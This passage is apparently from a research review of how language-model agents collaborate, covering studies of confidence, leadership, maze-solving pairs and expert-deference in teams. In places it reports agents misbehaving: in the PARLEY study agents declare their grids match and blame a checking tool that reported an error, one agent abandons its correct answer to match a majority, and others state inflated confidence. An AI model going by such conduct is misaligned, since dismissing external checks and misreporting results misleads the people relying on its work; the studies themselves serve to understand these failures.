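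The discussions helped modestly at best. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, GPT-5.4 Mini teams without special roles scored 82.6%, compared with 80.4% for averaging the agents' first beliefs. On a test of common sense, they scored 72.2%, compared with 72.6% for averaging. The evidence for the link between confidence and influence comes from only three models answering multiple-choice questions. Because no team mixed stronger and weaker models, the results do not show whether agents can recognise a more capable partner.

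Deferring to the more confident agent works badly when agents are sure of wrong answers. Suppose B always reports 95% confidence, while A accurately reports 80%. If the pair always defers to the more confident agent, it follows B in all 44 disagreements and scores 60%, 20 points worse than A alone.

Exaggeration on that scale is common. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one Ministral model's stated confidence averaged 98 out of 100 on hard arithmetic problems, but it got only 14% of them right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, while those given with 60 to 70% confidence were right 63% of the time. An agent's confidence in the second round was strongly correlated with its confidence in the first (0.69), but barely correlated with whether it was right (0.10).

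Talking does not reliably fix this. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by about 10 points in discussions that ended in a wrong answer and by less than 6 in those that ended in a right one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), listening to a debate lowered the confidence of judges running on Claude Sonnet 4, but higher confidence was a good sign of a right answer only among judges who started with a sound background belief. Among those who started with a mistaken one, it was a sign of a wrong answer, because the judges were surest of whatever fitted the belief they already held. A partner who sees only a judge's confidence cannot tell which kind of belief the judge started with.

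One remedy is to correct each agent's confidence before comparing agents. Elahi and colleagues do this by testing each model on questions with known answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes training that rewards models for stating accurate confidence and for using their partners' confidence well. Both methods need known answers. An agent can make a similar correction itself if it sees how its partner's past advice turned out, but it can't do this when the two first meet.

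### Leading a partner one has never met

Some research on ad hoc teamwork, or cooperation between strangers, looks at the problem from the leader's side. In *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013) asked how one agent can steer an unfamiliar partner, and Agmon and Stone (2012) extended the problem to larger teams. The agents repeatedly act at the same time and share one payoff that depends on all their actions. The leader knows every payoff. A follower assumes that the others will repeat their last action and picks its best reply.

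This example comes from *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams* (Agmon, Barrett and Stone, 2014). The leader chooses the row and the follower chooses the column. They start at the top left, where the payoff is 8.

| | b0 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| a1 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| a2 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| a3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The best payoff is 10, at the bottom right. If the leader jumps straight to a3, the follower is still on b0, so the team earns 1 for a round before the follower catches up. The leader does better to move one row at a time. It first plays a1, and the team earns 6. The follower then replies to a1 with b1 while the leader moves to a2, and the team earns 8. Finally, the follower replies to a2 with b3 as the leader reaches a3, and the team earns 10. Compared with earning 10 every round, the gradual route loses 6 points in total, 3 fewer than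 the jump.

The route works only if the leader has judged its partner correctly. If the partner also knows the payoffs and goes straight to b3, the leader's cautious first step earns the pair 1 instead of a possible 10. The leader must therefore estimate which types of agent a partner might be and how likely each is.

With two agents, a mistake lowers the payoff for a few rounds. In larger teams, it can make the best outcome permanently unreachable, which Agmon and colleagues call a point of no return. In their example, a leader is 80% sure that one teammate is also a leader. If it guesses the teammate's type correctly, the team reaches a payoff of 20 per round. If it guesses wrong, the team is stuck at an average of 3.5. Acting on the likelier type has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 16.7, against 6.8 for acting on the other. Assuming the least capable type can therefore be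 the worse choice, even though it looks safe. Such traps were rare in millions of randomly generated payoff tables, though the researchers caution that real tasks may differ.

Most of the assumptions behind these calculations fail for language-model agents. Alder and Birch do not know the payoffs, because their task is to find out which repair will work. They can talk, which this theory excludes, although *Communicating with Unknown Teammates* (Barrett, Agmon and colleagues, 2014) began to relax that restriction. Language models also do not follow a fixed rule that a leader could work out in advance. In the opinion equation's terms, a leader would have to estimate each partner's stubbornness, which may change with the question.

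Language models can also change their choices too often when following. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), groups chose numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. Players could not communicate and saw only feedback on the total. When the feedback gave the size of the error, 19% of players in the largest human groups kept the same number throughout the game, which made the group easier to steer. No language model did this. The models kept changing their numbers and tended to overshoot. The study tested older models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, and newer ones may be steadier.

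*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) drops the assumption that an agent already knows what its partner can do. Instead, the agent infers this by watching. After each shared task, it imagines partners with different abilities, simulates how each would have behaved, and favours those that match what it saw. In simulated household chores, it needed only a few tasks to form a good estimate. But a partner who leaves a heavy box alone may be unable to lift it or may have other plans, and the method did worse with people until the researchers allowed for several reasonable ways of doing a job. The agent must also know the goal and be able to simulate the task, and Birch could not simulate Alder's repair without already understanding the fault.

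## Pairs that must agree on every move: the maze experiments

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson and colleagues had pairs of agents agree on every step through a maze, without making either of them the leader. Mazes suit this test because a program can check any route. An agent can also solve a maze alone, so the experimenters can tell poor navigation from poor teamwork.

### One maze, two half-maps

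Each maze is a square grid of text symbols. The agents start in one cell and must reach another by moving up, down, left or right around the walls. Each agent has its own copy of the map with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together contain the whole maze. In this small invented example, @ is the start, * the goal, a dot a free cell, # a wall and ? a hidden cell:

```
first agent     second agent    whole maze
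@ . ? .         @ ? # ?         @ . # .
# ? . ?         ? . ? .         # . . .
. ? # ?         ? # ? .         . # # .
? . ? *         . ? # *         . . # *
```

The first agent can see that they must start by going right. Only the second agent can see that the cell below the next one is free.

The main experiments used 6×6 mazes with walls in 30% of the cells and solutions of seven to nine steps on average. A move counts as soon as both agents agree to it, and stepping into a wall ends the game. The agents alternate for up to 50 turns, or until one of them types a codeword to announce that they have reached the goal. They can otherwise write whatever they like, so they have to work out for themselves how to name the cells, whether to exchange maps and who should propose the moves.

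The instructions told each model that its partner was another AI agent, because models trained to please human users might agree too readily with a partner they believed was human. The instructions did not mention which model the partner ran on. They said that the game was timed and urged the agents to hurry, which may have discouraged some from exchanging maps first.

The score gives credit for partial progress:

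```
score = (a − b) / a
```

Here *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and *b* is the distance to the goal from the pair's last valid position. In the example, the shortest route is six steps. A pair that gets the first three right and then walks into a wall has three left, so it scores (6 − 3) / 6 = 0.5. Reaching the goal scores 1, and ending up farther from it than the start gives a negative score. Pairs can therefore earn a middling average while rarely finishing. Pairs of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 0.39 but completed only 1% of their mazes.

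### From working alone to working in pairs

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models from ten developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Each model attempted mazes alone with the whole map, then alone with two half-maps, then in conversation with a copy of itself, with each holding one half-map. Half of the models were almost perfect with the whole map. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine the half-maps alone. Nearly all did worse again when they worked with a copy, and the researchers call this last drop the collaboration gap. Coding agents also succeed less often in pairs than alone.

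The comparison is imperfect because a model working alone could review its whole route once before submitting it, while a pair had to commit to one step at a time. Conversation length probably doesn't explain the pairs' failures, since most conversations took 20 to 40 short messages and few failures came from running out of turns.

The gap varied widely between models. Pairs of gpt-5 scored 0.99 and lost almost nothing on larger mazes of up to 10×10, while pairs of gpt-5-nano scored 0.38. The gap tended to be largest for distilled models such as gpt-5-nano, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. Size alone does not explain the pattern, because pairs of grok-3-mini scored 0.90 and pairs of the larger grok-3 scored only 0.41.

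### Who sends the first message

The mixed pairs provide more evidence about leadership. Two copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 0.88. When o3 worked with gpt-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 sent the first message and 0.62 if gpt-4.1-mini did. The mixed pair completed 52% of the mazes when o3 went first and 31% when gpt-4.1-mini did.

Neither order did as well as two copies of o3, even though o3 could veto any move. A veto helps only if o3 can tell that a move is bad, and often only its partner's map shows the cell they would move into. If gpt-4.1-mini misreports a wall there, o3 may have no way to check the report.

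The table gives the average scores for several pairings.

| Stronger and weaker model | Two strong | Strong opens | Weak opens | Two weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, gpt-4.1-mini | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| grok-3-mini, gpt-4.1-mini | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| gpt-5, gpt-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| gpt-5-mini, gpt-5-nano | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| o3, gpt-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
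| gemini-2.5-pro, gemini-2.5-flash | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The effect of order is clear in the first two rows. The next two show the same pattern, but the margins of error overlap. Order made no difference for o3 and gpt-4.1, and the Gemini pair did better when the weaker model opened. That last result could be chance, but the transcripts suggest it happened because gemini-2.5-pro often wrote very short messages, which were enough for a copy of itself but gave a weaker partner too little information. When it opened a conversation with the small gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the pair scored 0.54, while the wordier gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.71 with the same partner. The best maze-solver is therefore not always the best agent to open the conversation.

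Mixed pairs occasionally did worse or better than either model did with a copy of itself. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-4.1-mini did worse together, whichever of them opened. Claude-sonnet-4 scored 0.48 with a copy of itself but 0.86 with gemini-2.5-flash when gemini-2.5-flash opened. Two copies of gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.76, though the difference between 0.86 and 0.76 is within the margin of error.

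### How an opening message sets the terms

Davidson and colleagues explain why the first message matters so much by pointing to grounding, the process by which partners make sure they understand each other's words in the same way. Psychologists studied grounding in human conversation long before language models existed. In a maze, it means agreeing on where the pair is, what each symbol means and how to name a cell.

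In one conversation between two copies of grok-3, the agents never discussed how to write coordinates. The first wrote positions as row, then column, and the second as column, then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) read the same both ways, so they didn't reveal the mismatch. The second agent then reported a wall at (1,2). The first agent's map correctly showed a free cell there, but the agent accepted the correction from its equally capable partner, apologised and agreed to go down instead, where there really was a wall.

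In a typical first message, o3 said it was counting rows and columns from zero at the top left, listed every cell on its map, and asked about the hidden cells next to the start. In its first message, gpt-4.1-mini described the cells around the start and asked what its partner could see there, but offered no way to name a position.

When gpt-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its style. In one such conversation, gpt-4.1-mini proposed moving right and asked whether its partner agreed. In reply, o3 accepted the move, introduced coordinates and proposed another step to the right. It did not send its full map, although it had done so when it opened a conversation itself. In turn, gpt-4.1-mini adopted o3's coordinates. Across the experiments, agents tended to adjust the length of their messages to their partner's.

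In these conversations, the agent that spoke first often led without trying to, by setting the terms. The second agent could still refuse any move, but it gave up its own way of working, and o3's way was much better.

To check the link between grounding and success, the researchers had two language models label 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings. A conversation earned one point for each agent that confirmed the start and goal, one for each that shared its map and one for each that merged the maps. It earned up to two more for merging the maps early, and the researchers divided the total by eight. If both agents confirmed the start and goal and shared their maps, but only one gradually merged them, the conversation would score (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 8 = 0.75. Pairings with higher grounding scores got farther through the maze, with a correlation of 0.69.

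Planning ahead seems to explain part of this. Pairs that planned more than three moves at a time averaged 0.75, against 0.47 for those that planned less far ahead. But planning was linked to better results only when the agents had done the grounding first, which makes sense because agents can't plan a route through cells they know nothing about. The analysis controlled for model strength and maze difficulty, but it is observational, and a moderately strong unmeasured cause could account for the apparent role of planning.

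### A partner that pushed back

Good grounding also makes it easier to resist a mistaken partner. In one conversation, grok-3-mini proposed moving down to a cell, but gemini-2.5-flash objected that its own map showed a wall there and suggested going back. Because gemini-2.5-flash had already shared its map, grok-3-mini could check the cell. It replied that the map showed a free path and asked again whether its partner agreed. Gemini-2.5-flash acknowledged that it had misread its map and accepted the move.

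An agent should normally defer to its partner about the partner's own map, but grok-3-mini had a specific reason not to in this case. When gemini-2.5-flash made a similar mistake, gpt-4.1 responded less firmly. It confirmed that its own map showed a wall, but treated the contradiction as unresolved and suggested avoiding the cell. This was safe but left the error uncorrected.

With gpt-4.1-mini, grok-3-mini scored 0.74 when it opened and 0.42 when it went second, a larger drop than o3's. The table therefore only partly supports Davidson and colleagues' description of grok-3-mini as an especially capable collaborator that keeps its high scores with weaker partners. Challenging wrong objections helps with individual moves, but apparently could not make up for a poor start.

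About half of the labelled conversations contained some disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about 40% lower between copies of one model than between different models. Conversations opened by a weak model seemed to contain fewer disputes than those opened by a medium-strength model, which the researchers read as a sign of compliance, though the evidence is weak. When disputes arose, strong models that spoke second were more likely than medium-strength ones to argue about strategy or the meaning of words. These figures don't show who gave way or whether that agent was right to do so.

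### Relay inference: opening or rescuing

If the first message makes the difference, a strong model should help even if it leaves the conversation right after sending it. Davidson and colleagues tested this with a method they call relay inference, in which one model replaces another partway through the conversation. They wanted to know at what point a strong model would help most if the other party has chosen a cheap one.

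In the first version, o3 opens a conversation with a weak model. After a set number of turns, a second copy of the weak model replaces o3, and the two copies finish the maze. In the second version, two copies of the weak model begin, and o3 later replaces one of them. The hand-over came after two, four, six or eight turns, with at least 100 runs for each combination. The weak model was gpt-4.1-mini in one set of runs and gemini-2.5-flash-lite in another.

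Because the agents alternate, o3 wrote only one message when the hand-over came after two turns. That message substantially raised the scores of both weak models. It gave them a coordinate system and a clear request for information, and they mostly had to continue in the same way. It could not have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only half the map.

Rescue worked less well, and o3 could do less the longer the weak models had been talking. The researchers again suspect style imitation, with o3 copying the vague local moves that fill the conversation it inherits. A simpler possibility is that the weak models had already agreed to step into a wall, which no later partner can undo.

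In the opening relay, once o3 has left, two equally weak agents are talking to each other. They do better because they have inherited a better way of talking. This makes the order effect harder to explain by deference, since neither agent has a stronger partner to defer to.

### What the mazes leave open about recognition

Davidson and colleagues measured which agent went first and how far the pair got. They did not measure whether either agent recognised the more capable one, or ask the agents to rate each other. When gpt-4.1-mini followed o3's coordinates, it might have judged o3 to be the better navigator, or it might have continued in whatever format it found. Either would produce the same score. o3's behaviour favours the second explanation, because it adopted gpt-4.1-mini's style and would have had little reason to do so if it had correctly judged gpt-4.1-mini to be weaker.

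An experiment on recognition would have to keep the opening message the same and vary what the agent knows about its partner. It would also help to ask each agent in private whose judgement it trusted more.

The grading adds some uncertainty. Gpt-4.1 extracted the agreed moves from each transcript, and a program then tried many readings of the coordinates and kept the most favourable one. When o3 and gemini-2.5-flash regraded a sample of the same-model conversations, the scores agreed well overall, but at least one of them disputed 29% of the runs that gpt-4.1 had marked as successes, compared with 5% of the failures. The software also misjudged some conversations in which pairs of gpt-5 named cells in a form it could not read, such as "r1c2", or pairs of claude-sonnet-4 split up to explore separately, which the rules did not clearly forbid. The researchers found such cases rare, but the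 grading partly explains the low score for pairs of claude-sonnet-4.

All 32 models date from 2025 or earlier. Since gpt-5 was already close to perfect when paired with a copy of itself, a 6×6 maze is probably too easy to reveal a gap between two copies of today's best models. The maze can still be hard for unequal pairs. Even gpt-5 scored only 0.73 when gpt-5-nano opened.

### A rerun with newer models

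The evidence for an order effect between unequal models still comes mainly from these maze experiments, because the later studies of free dialogue described here paired copies of the same model. Those studies do show whether grounding remains a problem.

The closest rerun is in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026). It used 6×6 mazes with the same density of walls, but each maze had only one correct route, and a pair succeeded only if it got every move right. The agents exchanged messages for a fixed number of rounds before each move, and the last speaker's choice counted even if the other agent disagreed.

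When each agent received its partner's full response, pairs of GPT-4.1-mini and pairs of the newer GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes. The GPT-4.1-mini result fits the original study, in which its pairs completed 1%. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it worked alone with the whole map, so it could navigate well. The gap between solo and paired performance therefore persisted in at least one small model from 2026.

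Shi and colleagues also show how an opener can dominate even when both agents reason perfectly. Suppose two agents must answer a yes-or-no question and may send each other only their current answer. The opener has two clues. The first makes yes 70% likely, so it says yes. Its partner's clue moves the probability to either 85% or 55%, and the partner says yes in both cases. The opener's second clue shifts the probability by another 10 points, in a direction that depends on the partner's clue. The probability can rise from 85% to 95%, or fall from 55% to 45%, in which case the right answer is no. The opener heard the same yes in both cases and can't tell them apart, so it sticks to its first answer, and the pair never uses the remaining clues. With these numbers, the pair gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. If the partner had said "55%" instead of "yes", the opener would have known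 to switch.

Exact probabilities solve the problem in theory, but the probabilities that language models report are seldom exact. Asking GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano to report probabilities made little difference or made them perform worse. Shi and colleagues then trained a small program on 100 solved mazes to correct the reported probabilities before passing them on. After four rounds, every model's success rate was at least double its rate with uncorrected probabilities. Much of the gain may be specific to these mazes, because the route ran from top left to bottom right and the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right worked about as well as the trained program.

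Models also seem to waste much of a conversation in other games. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) gave pairs a fixed budget of text and divided it over different numbers of turns. The models often did no better in a long exchange than when one agent summarised what it knew and the other acted immediately. People used less text to do about as well as the models, and their dialogues were more coherent. This fits the relay result, in which one well-organised message achieved a great deal.

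### Puzzles in which the agents see different things

Two further studies moved from mazes to other tasks. Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, ran 400 dialogues between copies of GPT-4o. Despite its date, the study says nothing about newer models, since GPT-4o is older than many of those in the maze experiments. The agents looked at screenshots and talked until they solved the puzzle or reached 30 turns. They succeeded 60.5% of the time overall:

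| Task | What the pair had to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Scene Comparison | Find the differences between two versions of a scene | 80% |
| Grid Coordination | Copy a pattern when one agent can place only X and the other only O | 73% |
| Map Task | Guide a partner who can move but cannot see the map | 55% |
| Tangram Reference | Describe abstract shapes so that a partner can put them in order | 34% |

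Early progress was associated with success here too. Only 37% of the dialogues still running at turn 12 eventually succeeded, and only 19% of those still running at turn 20 did. Hernandez and Wilson infer from this that misunderstandings compound when agents don't establish a shared understanding quickly. But harder puzzles would also take longer and fail more often, so the pattern does not establish that a bad start caused the failures.

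Agents sometimes deferred to a partner who disagreed with them, even when their own position was correct. The researchers contrast this with people, who tend to put too much weight on their own point of view. They base this observation on excerpts and did not measure how often it happened. In another excerpt, a checking tool reported that one square of the grid was still wrong, but both agents declared that the grids matched perfectly and blamed the tool. They trusted their agreement over better evidence from outside, and a team that checks only whether its members agree would have missed the mistake.

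Ignoring feedback was the clearest sign of failure overall. It appeared in 78.5% of failed dialogues and 21.5% of successful ones, according to GPT-4o, which also acted as the judge. Hernandez and Wilson then instructed the agents to question their assumptions, change a strategy that had failed twice and confirm a shared understanding before going on. The success rate rose to 70.5% over 200 new dialogues. Because they added all the instructions at once, it is unclear whether less compliance contributed to the improvement.

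*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. In its version of the Map Task, a guide sees a route among landmarks and describes it to a follower, who has to draw it on a map that shows only the landmarks. The guide leads because only it can see the route. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 pairs reproduced the route with an accuracy of 0.52. When the guide could also watch the follower draw, accuracy rose to 0.98, and corrections rose from none to 36% of the follower's drawing actions. GPT-5.5 could evidently do the task, but the guide had to see its partner's mistakes to get them corrected.

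Watching helped Claude 4.6 Sonnet less, raising its score from 0.45 to 0.61, and pairs of Qwen3.6 did worse with it. Pairs of Llama-4 scored 0.05 without watching. In one Llama-4 run, the guide directed the follower towards a stone wall without checking whether the follower could identify it. The Llama-4 agents still reported an average confidence of 0.95 in their understanding of the situation, so a partner could not have used that figure to judge their competence.

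Chen and colleagues also tried instructions, based on theories of human teamwork, that told agents to maintain common ground and keep track of what their teammates were thinking. On the basic Map Task, these instructions raised Claude 4.6 Sonnet's accuracy from 0.45 to 0.72 but slightly lowered GPT-5.5's.

In another task, three agents each held private facts about several candidates and had to choose the best one. When messages were limited to 15 words, the same instructions cut GPT-5.5's accuracy from 100% to zero. The researchers noticed that agents sometimes took the instructions as a call for politeness and settled on an early consensus instead of asking for missing facts. The size of the drop is less reliable than it looks, because every accuracy reported for this task is a multiple of one third, so each figure may come from a single session of three agents.

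## Teams told who their expert is

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu and colleagues told some teams which member was the expert and left other teams to work it out. Agents in the maze experiments were told nothing about each other's ability, so those experiments could not show whether agents recognised a stronger partner.

### Three ranking tasks

The first experiments use exercises from research on human teams. In the moon task, a crew has crash-landed and must rank 15 salvaged items, such as water and a box of matches, by their value for survival. Lost at Sea is a similar exercise set after a yacht fire. The score is the total distance between the team's ranking and a ranking by specialists from NASA (moon) or the US Coast Guard (sea), so lower is better. For example, an item ranked third that should be first adds two points. The worst possible score is 112, and random rankings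 would average about 75.

In Student Body President, the team ranks four election candidates. The basic facts that every agent sees suggest the wrong ranking, and most of the team can't see the additional facts needed to find the right one. The worst possible score is 8, and guessing would average 5.

The researchers created an expert by giving one agent all the special information. In the survival tasks, this was the specialists' reasoning about each item, and in the election, it was all the hidden facts. In a second version, they divided the information among the four agents, so each was the expert on part of the problem.

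Each agent ranked the items in private, then told the team its ranking. The team then held four rounds of discussion, each with a new random speaking order. Every agent could read everything said so far, and none had a special role. At the end, the agents answered separately and the majority view became the team's answer. An earlier version of the paper instead describes one randomly chosen agent answering for the team. Both versions give the same ranking results, so it is unclear which rule produced them.

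Pappu and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, teams had an expert but did not know which member it was. In the second, the researchers told the agents who the expert was before the discussion, and instructed them to start from the expert's complete ranking, change an item only for a specific reason, and avoid averaging. In the third, the expert worked alone.

These conditions split a team's shortfall relative to its expert into two parts. The identification gap is how much the team improves when it learns who the expert is. The leveraging gap is how far the team falls short of the expert alone even then. A team achieves strong synergy if it does at least as well as its best member would alone. Weak synergy only requires it to do at least as well as its average member, which the teams consistently did.

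### Knowing the expert and not following

The table gives the average error when one agent had all the special information. The last column comes from a separate test in which all four agents had it.

| Task | Expert not named | Expert named | Expert alone | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 25.1 | 25.4 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 21.4 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

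Naming the expert made no difference in the moon task and removed about one point of a ten-point shortfall in Lost at Sea. Nearly all the loss in these two tasks therefore came from failing to use the expert. But in the election task, naming the expert closed more than 40% of the gap. Teams in that task that did not know their expert scored worse than they would have by guessing, probably because the facts they all shared were misleading.

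Teams of four experts followed the same procedure and did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion is unlikely to have done harm just by adding noise. The teams did badly only when most members lacked the information.

When each agent was the expert on part of the problem, telling the team who knew what helped a little. The error fell from 30.1 to 29.4 in the moon task, from 30.9 to 29.5 in the sea task, and from 5.0 to 3.8 in the election task. In the election task, an agent with all the facts had an error of 2.6, and the remaining gap between it and the team could be chance. That agent was not a member of the team, so these figures measure how well the agents pooled their knowledge more than whether they deferred.

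The researchers also had a program called GEPA repeatedly rewrite the moon instruction and keep the version that worked best. The error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The winning instruction called copying the expert's ranking exactly "the safest strategy". Pappu and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the team's deliberation and not in the wording. But the new wording closed two-thirds of the gap to the expert, so these agents could evidently defer when told to, though copying the ranking leaves them little to discuss.

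All the ranking teams ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or a mix of the two. Both are small models from 2024, and current models may follow such instructions more closely.

### Splitting the difference

In one moon conversation, a teammate wanted to move a portable heater up to seventh place. The expert refused, because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and their spacesuits already controlled the temperature. A third agent granted that the expert had a point and then proposed eighth place as a compromise.

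Pappu and colleagues call this integrative compromise, in which the agent treats the expert's view as one more opinion to balance against the others. They contrast it with a theory of authority associated with the philosopher Joseph Raz, on which a recognised expert's judgement should replace a layperson's reasoning instead of being added to it. On that view, the third agent should have left the heater where the expert put it unless the agent could find a mistake.

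The researchers had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the behaviour in turns where agents disagreed about the ranking after learning who the expert was, using about 30 conversations for each task. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels. The table shows how strongly each behaviour was correlated with the team's shortfall. A positive number means that more of the behaviour went with a worse result.

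| Behaviour | Moon | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert defers | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-expert splits the difference | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert holds firm | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

In the moon and election tasks, teams did better when the other agents deferred to the expert, and worse when they compromised or the expert gave way. The correlation for experts holding firm was not statistically significant in the moon task, and none of the correlations was significant in Lost at Sea.

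These are correlations, so compromise may not have caused the bad results. Agents whose first rankings are far from the expert's have more to compromise about, and they would also tend to make the team's ranking worse. The analysis also pools teams that ran on different models, and one model might both compromise more and rank items less well.

Experts can defer to the majority even when nobody tells them to agree. In a transcript from *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), several agents estimate a quantity. The agent closest to the right answer divided its correct result by ten to match the majority, although its instructions said that consensus was not the goal.

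Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because their developers train them to be agreeable. They did not compare the models with versions that lacked this training, which would be the obvious test.

### Larger teams dilute the expert

Pappu and colleagues repeated the ranking tasks with teams of two, four and eight. Larger teams fell further short of their expert in all three tasks, whether or not they knew who it was, with correlations between team size and shortfall of 0.32 to 0.59. The researchers call this expertise dilution. They suggest that each extra member adds pressure to compromise, or that larger groups are harder to coordinate.

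Averaging alone could produce the same effect. Suppose an item belongs in 12th place and the expert puts it there, but everyone else puts it 4th. If the team averages the places, a pair puts the item 8th, a team of four puts it 6th and a team of eight puts it 5th. The error grows from four places to seven without any extra social pressure, because the expert's share of the team shrinks from a half to an eighth. Every team in the experiment had one expert, so the results can't separate the effect of team size from that of the expert's share. Testing a team of eight with four experts would help to separate them.

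### Do people do better?

Pappu and colleagues contrast this with human teams, which they say perform as well as their expert once they know who it is. They cite *The effects of member expertise on group decision-making and performance* (Bonner, Baumann and Dalal, 2002) and two studies by Yetton and Bottger from the early 1980s.

Other accounts of this research are more modest. *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?* (Baumann and Bonner, 2013), written by two of the 2002 study's three authors, states that groups weigh information better and generally perform better when their members know who is expert at what. The comparison is with uninformed groups, so it does not show that informed groups match their expert.

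Bottger's thesis, *Group composition and performance*, reports four studies of the moon task with 400 people. People's influence depended mainly on their expertise, although they thought it depended mainly on how much somebody talked. Larger groups also performed better, whereas larger teams of agents performed worse. The comparison is unfair because a larger group of people is more likely to include someone who is good at the task, while Pappu and colleagues gave every team of agents exactly one expert.

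Hamada, Nakayama and Saiki (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation*, cite Yetton and Bottger only for the finding that groups beat individuals on the moon task. In their own study, 25 groups of students also beat individuals, but did no better than a ranking made by averaging their members' rankings.

Human groups often fall short of their best member too. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) had 48 groups of about three students rank items for surviving a plane crash in northern Canada. On average, the groups scored 5.5 points worse than their best member. Groups told to find their most capable member and build on that person's answer still scored 6.2 points worse. They had to identify that person themselves, so the result doesn't show whether they failed to recognize their best member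 or failed to use that member's answer.

People also tend to give everyone's opinion equal weight, perhaps because it helps avoid conflict. *Making better decisions in groups* calls this "equality bias". In experiments in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, people worked in pairs to judge faint signals. When partners had very unequal abilities, the pair did worse than the better partner alone. This disadvantage disappeared when partners had to convey their confidence through a non-verbal system instead of free discussion.

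People may well use a known expert better than these small models did, but the human studies give little support for the claim that people reliably do as well as their expert. The studies also show that people, like language models, compromise between the expert's view and the views of others.

### What the benchmark scores show

Pappu and colleagues then moved to standard AI tests and stronger models. Each team had four different models, such as o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other tests were MMLU-Pro, SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. The expert could change from one question to the next.

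The figures are percentages of correct answers. The last column credits a team with every question that at least one member answered correctly alone.

| Test | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
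| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

Teams that knew who their expert was scored 3.7% to 24.2% below that expert. The paper's headline claim is that the gap is 6.3% to 41.1% even when teams know, but that range compares the expert's scores, in the last column, with those of teams that did not know. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the expert scored 47.5 and the teams that did not know scored 28, a gap of (47.5 − 28) / 47.5, or 41.1%.

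The last column is also a very demanding standard. If agents A and B from the earlier example scored 85% together, they would beat A's 80% but still fall almost 8% short of the 92% available from perfect choice. Even lucky guesses raise the standard. If four agents guessed independently on questions with four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time, though nobody could tell which.

Teams that knew their expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests, which is strong synergy in the ordinary sense, though the 1.5-point lead on MATH-500 could easily be chance with only 100 questions. Teams that did not know their expert did slightly worse than the best model on four tests and much worse on MATH-500. Pappu and colleagues point out that these teams are more realistic, since real systems seldom tell agents who is expert at what.

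The split between identifying the expert and using its expertise also looks different here than on the ranking tasks. Naming the expert closed 55% of the gap between the team and the ideal on GPQA (7 of 12.8 points), 75% on MATH-500 and 80% on SimpleQA, so the larger problem on these three tests was identifying the expert. Naming the expert closed 41% of the gap on Humanity's Last Exam and none of it on MMLU-Pro.

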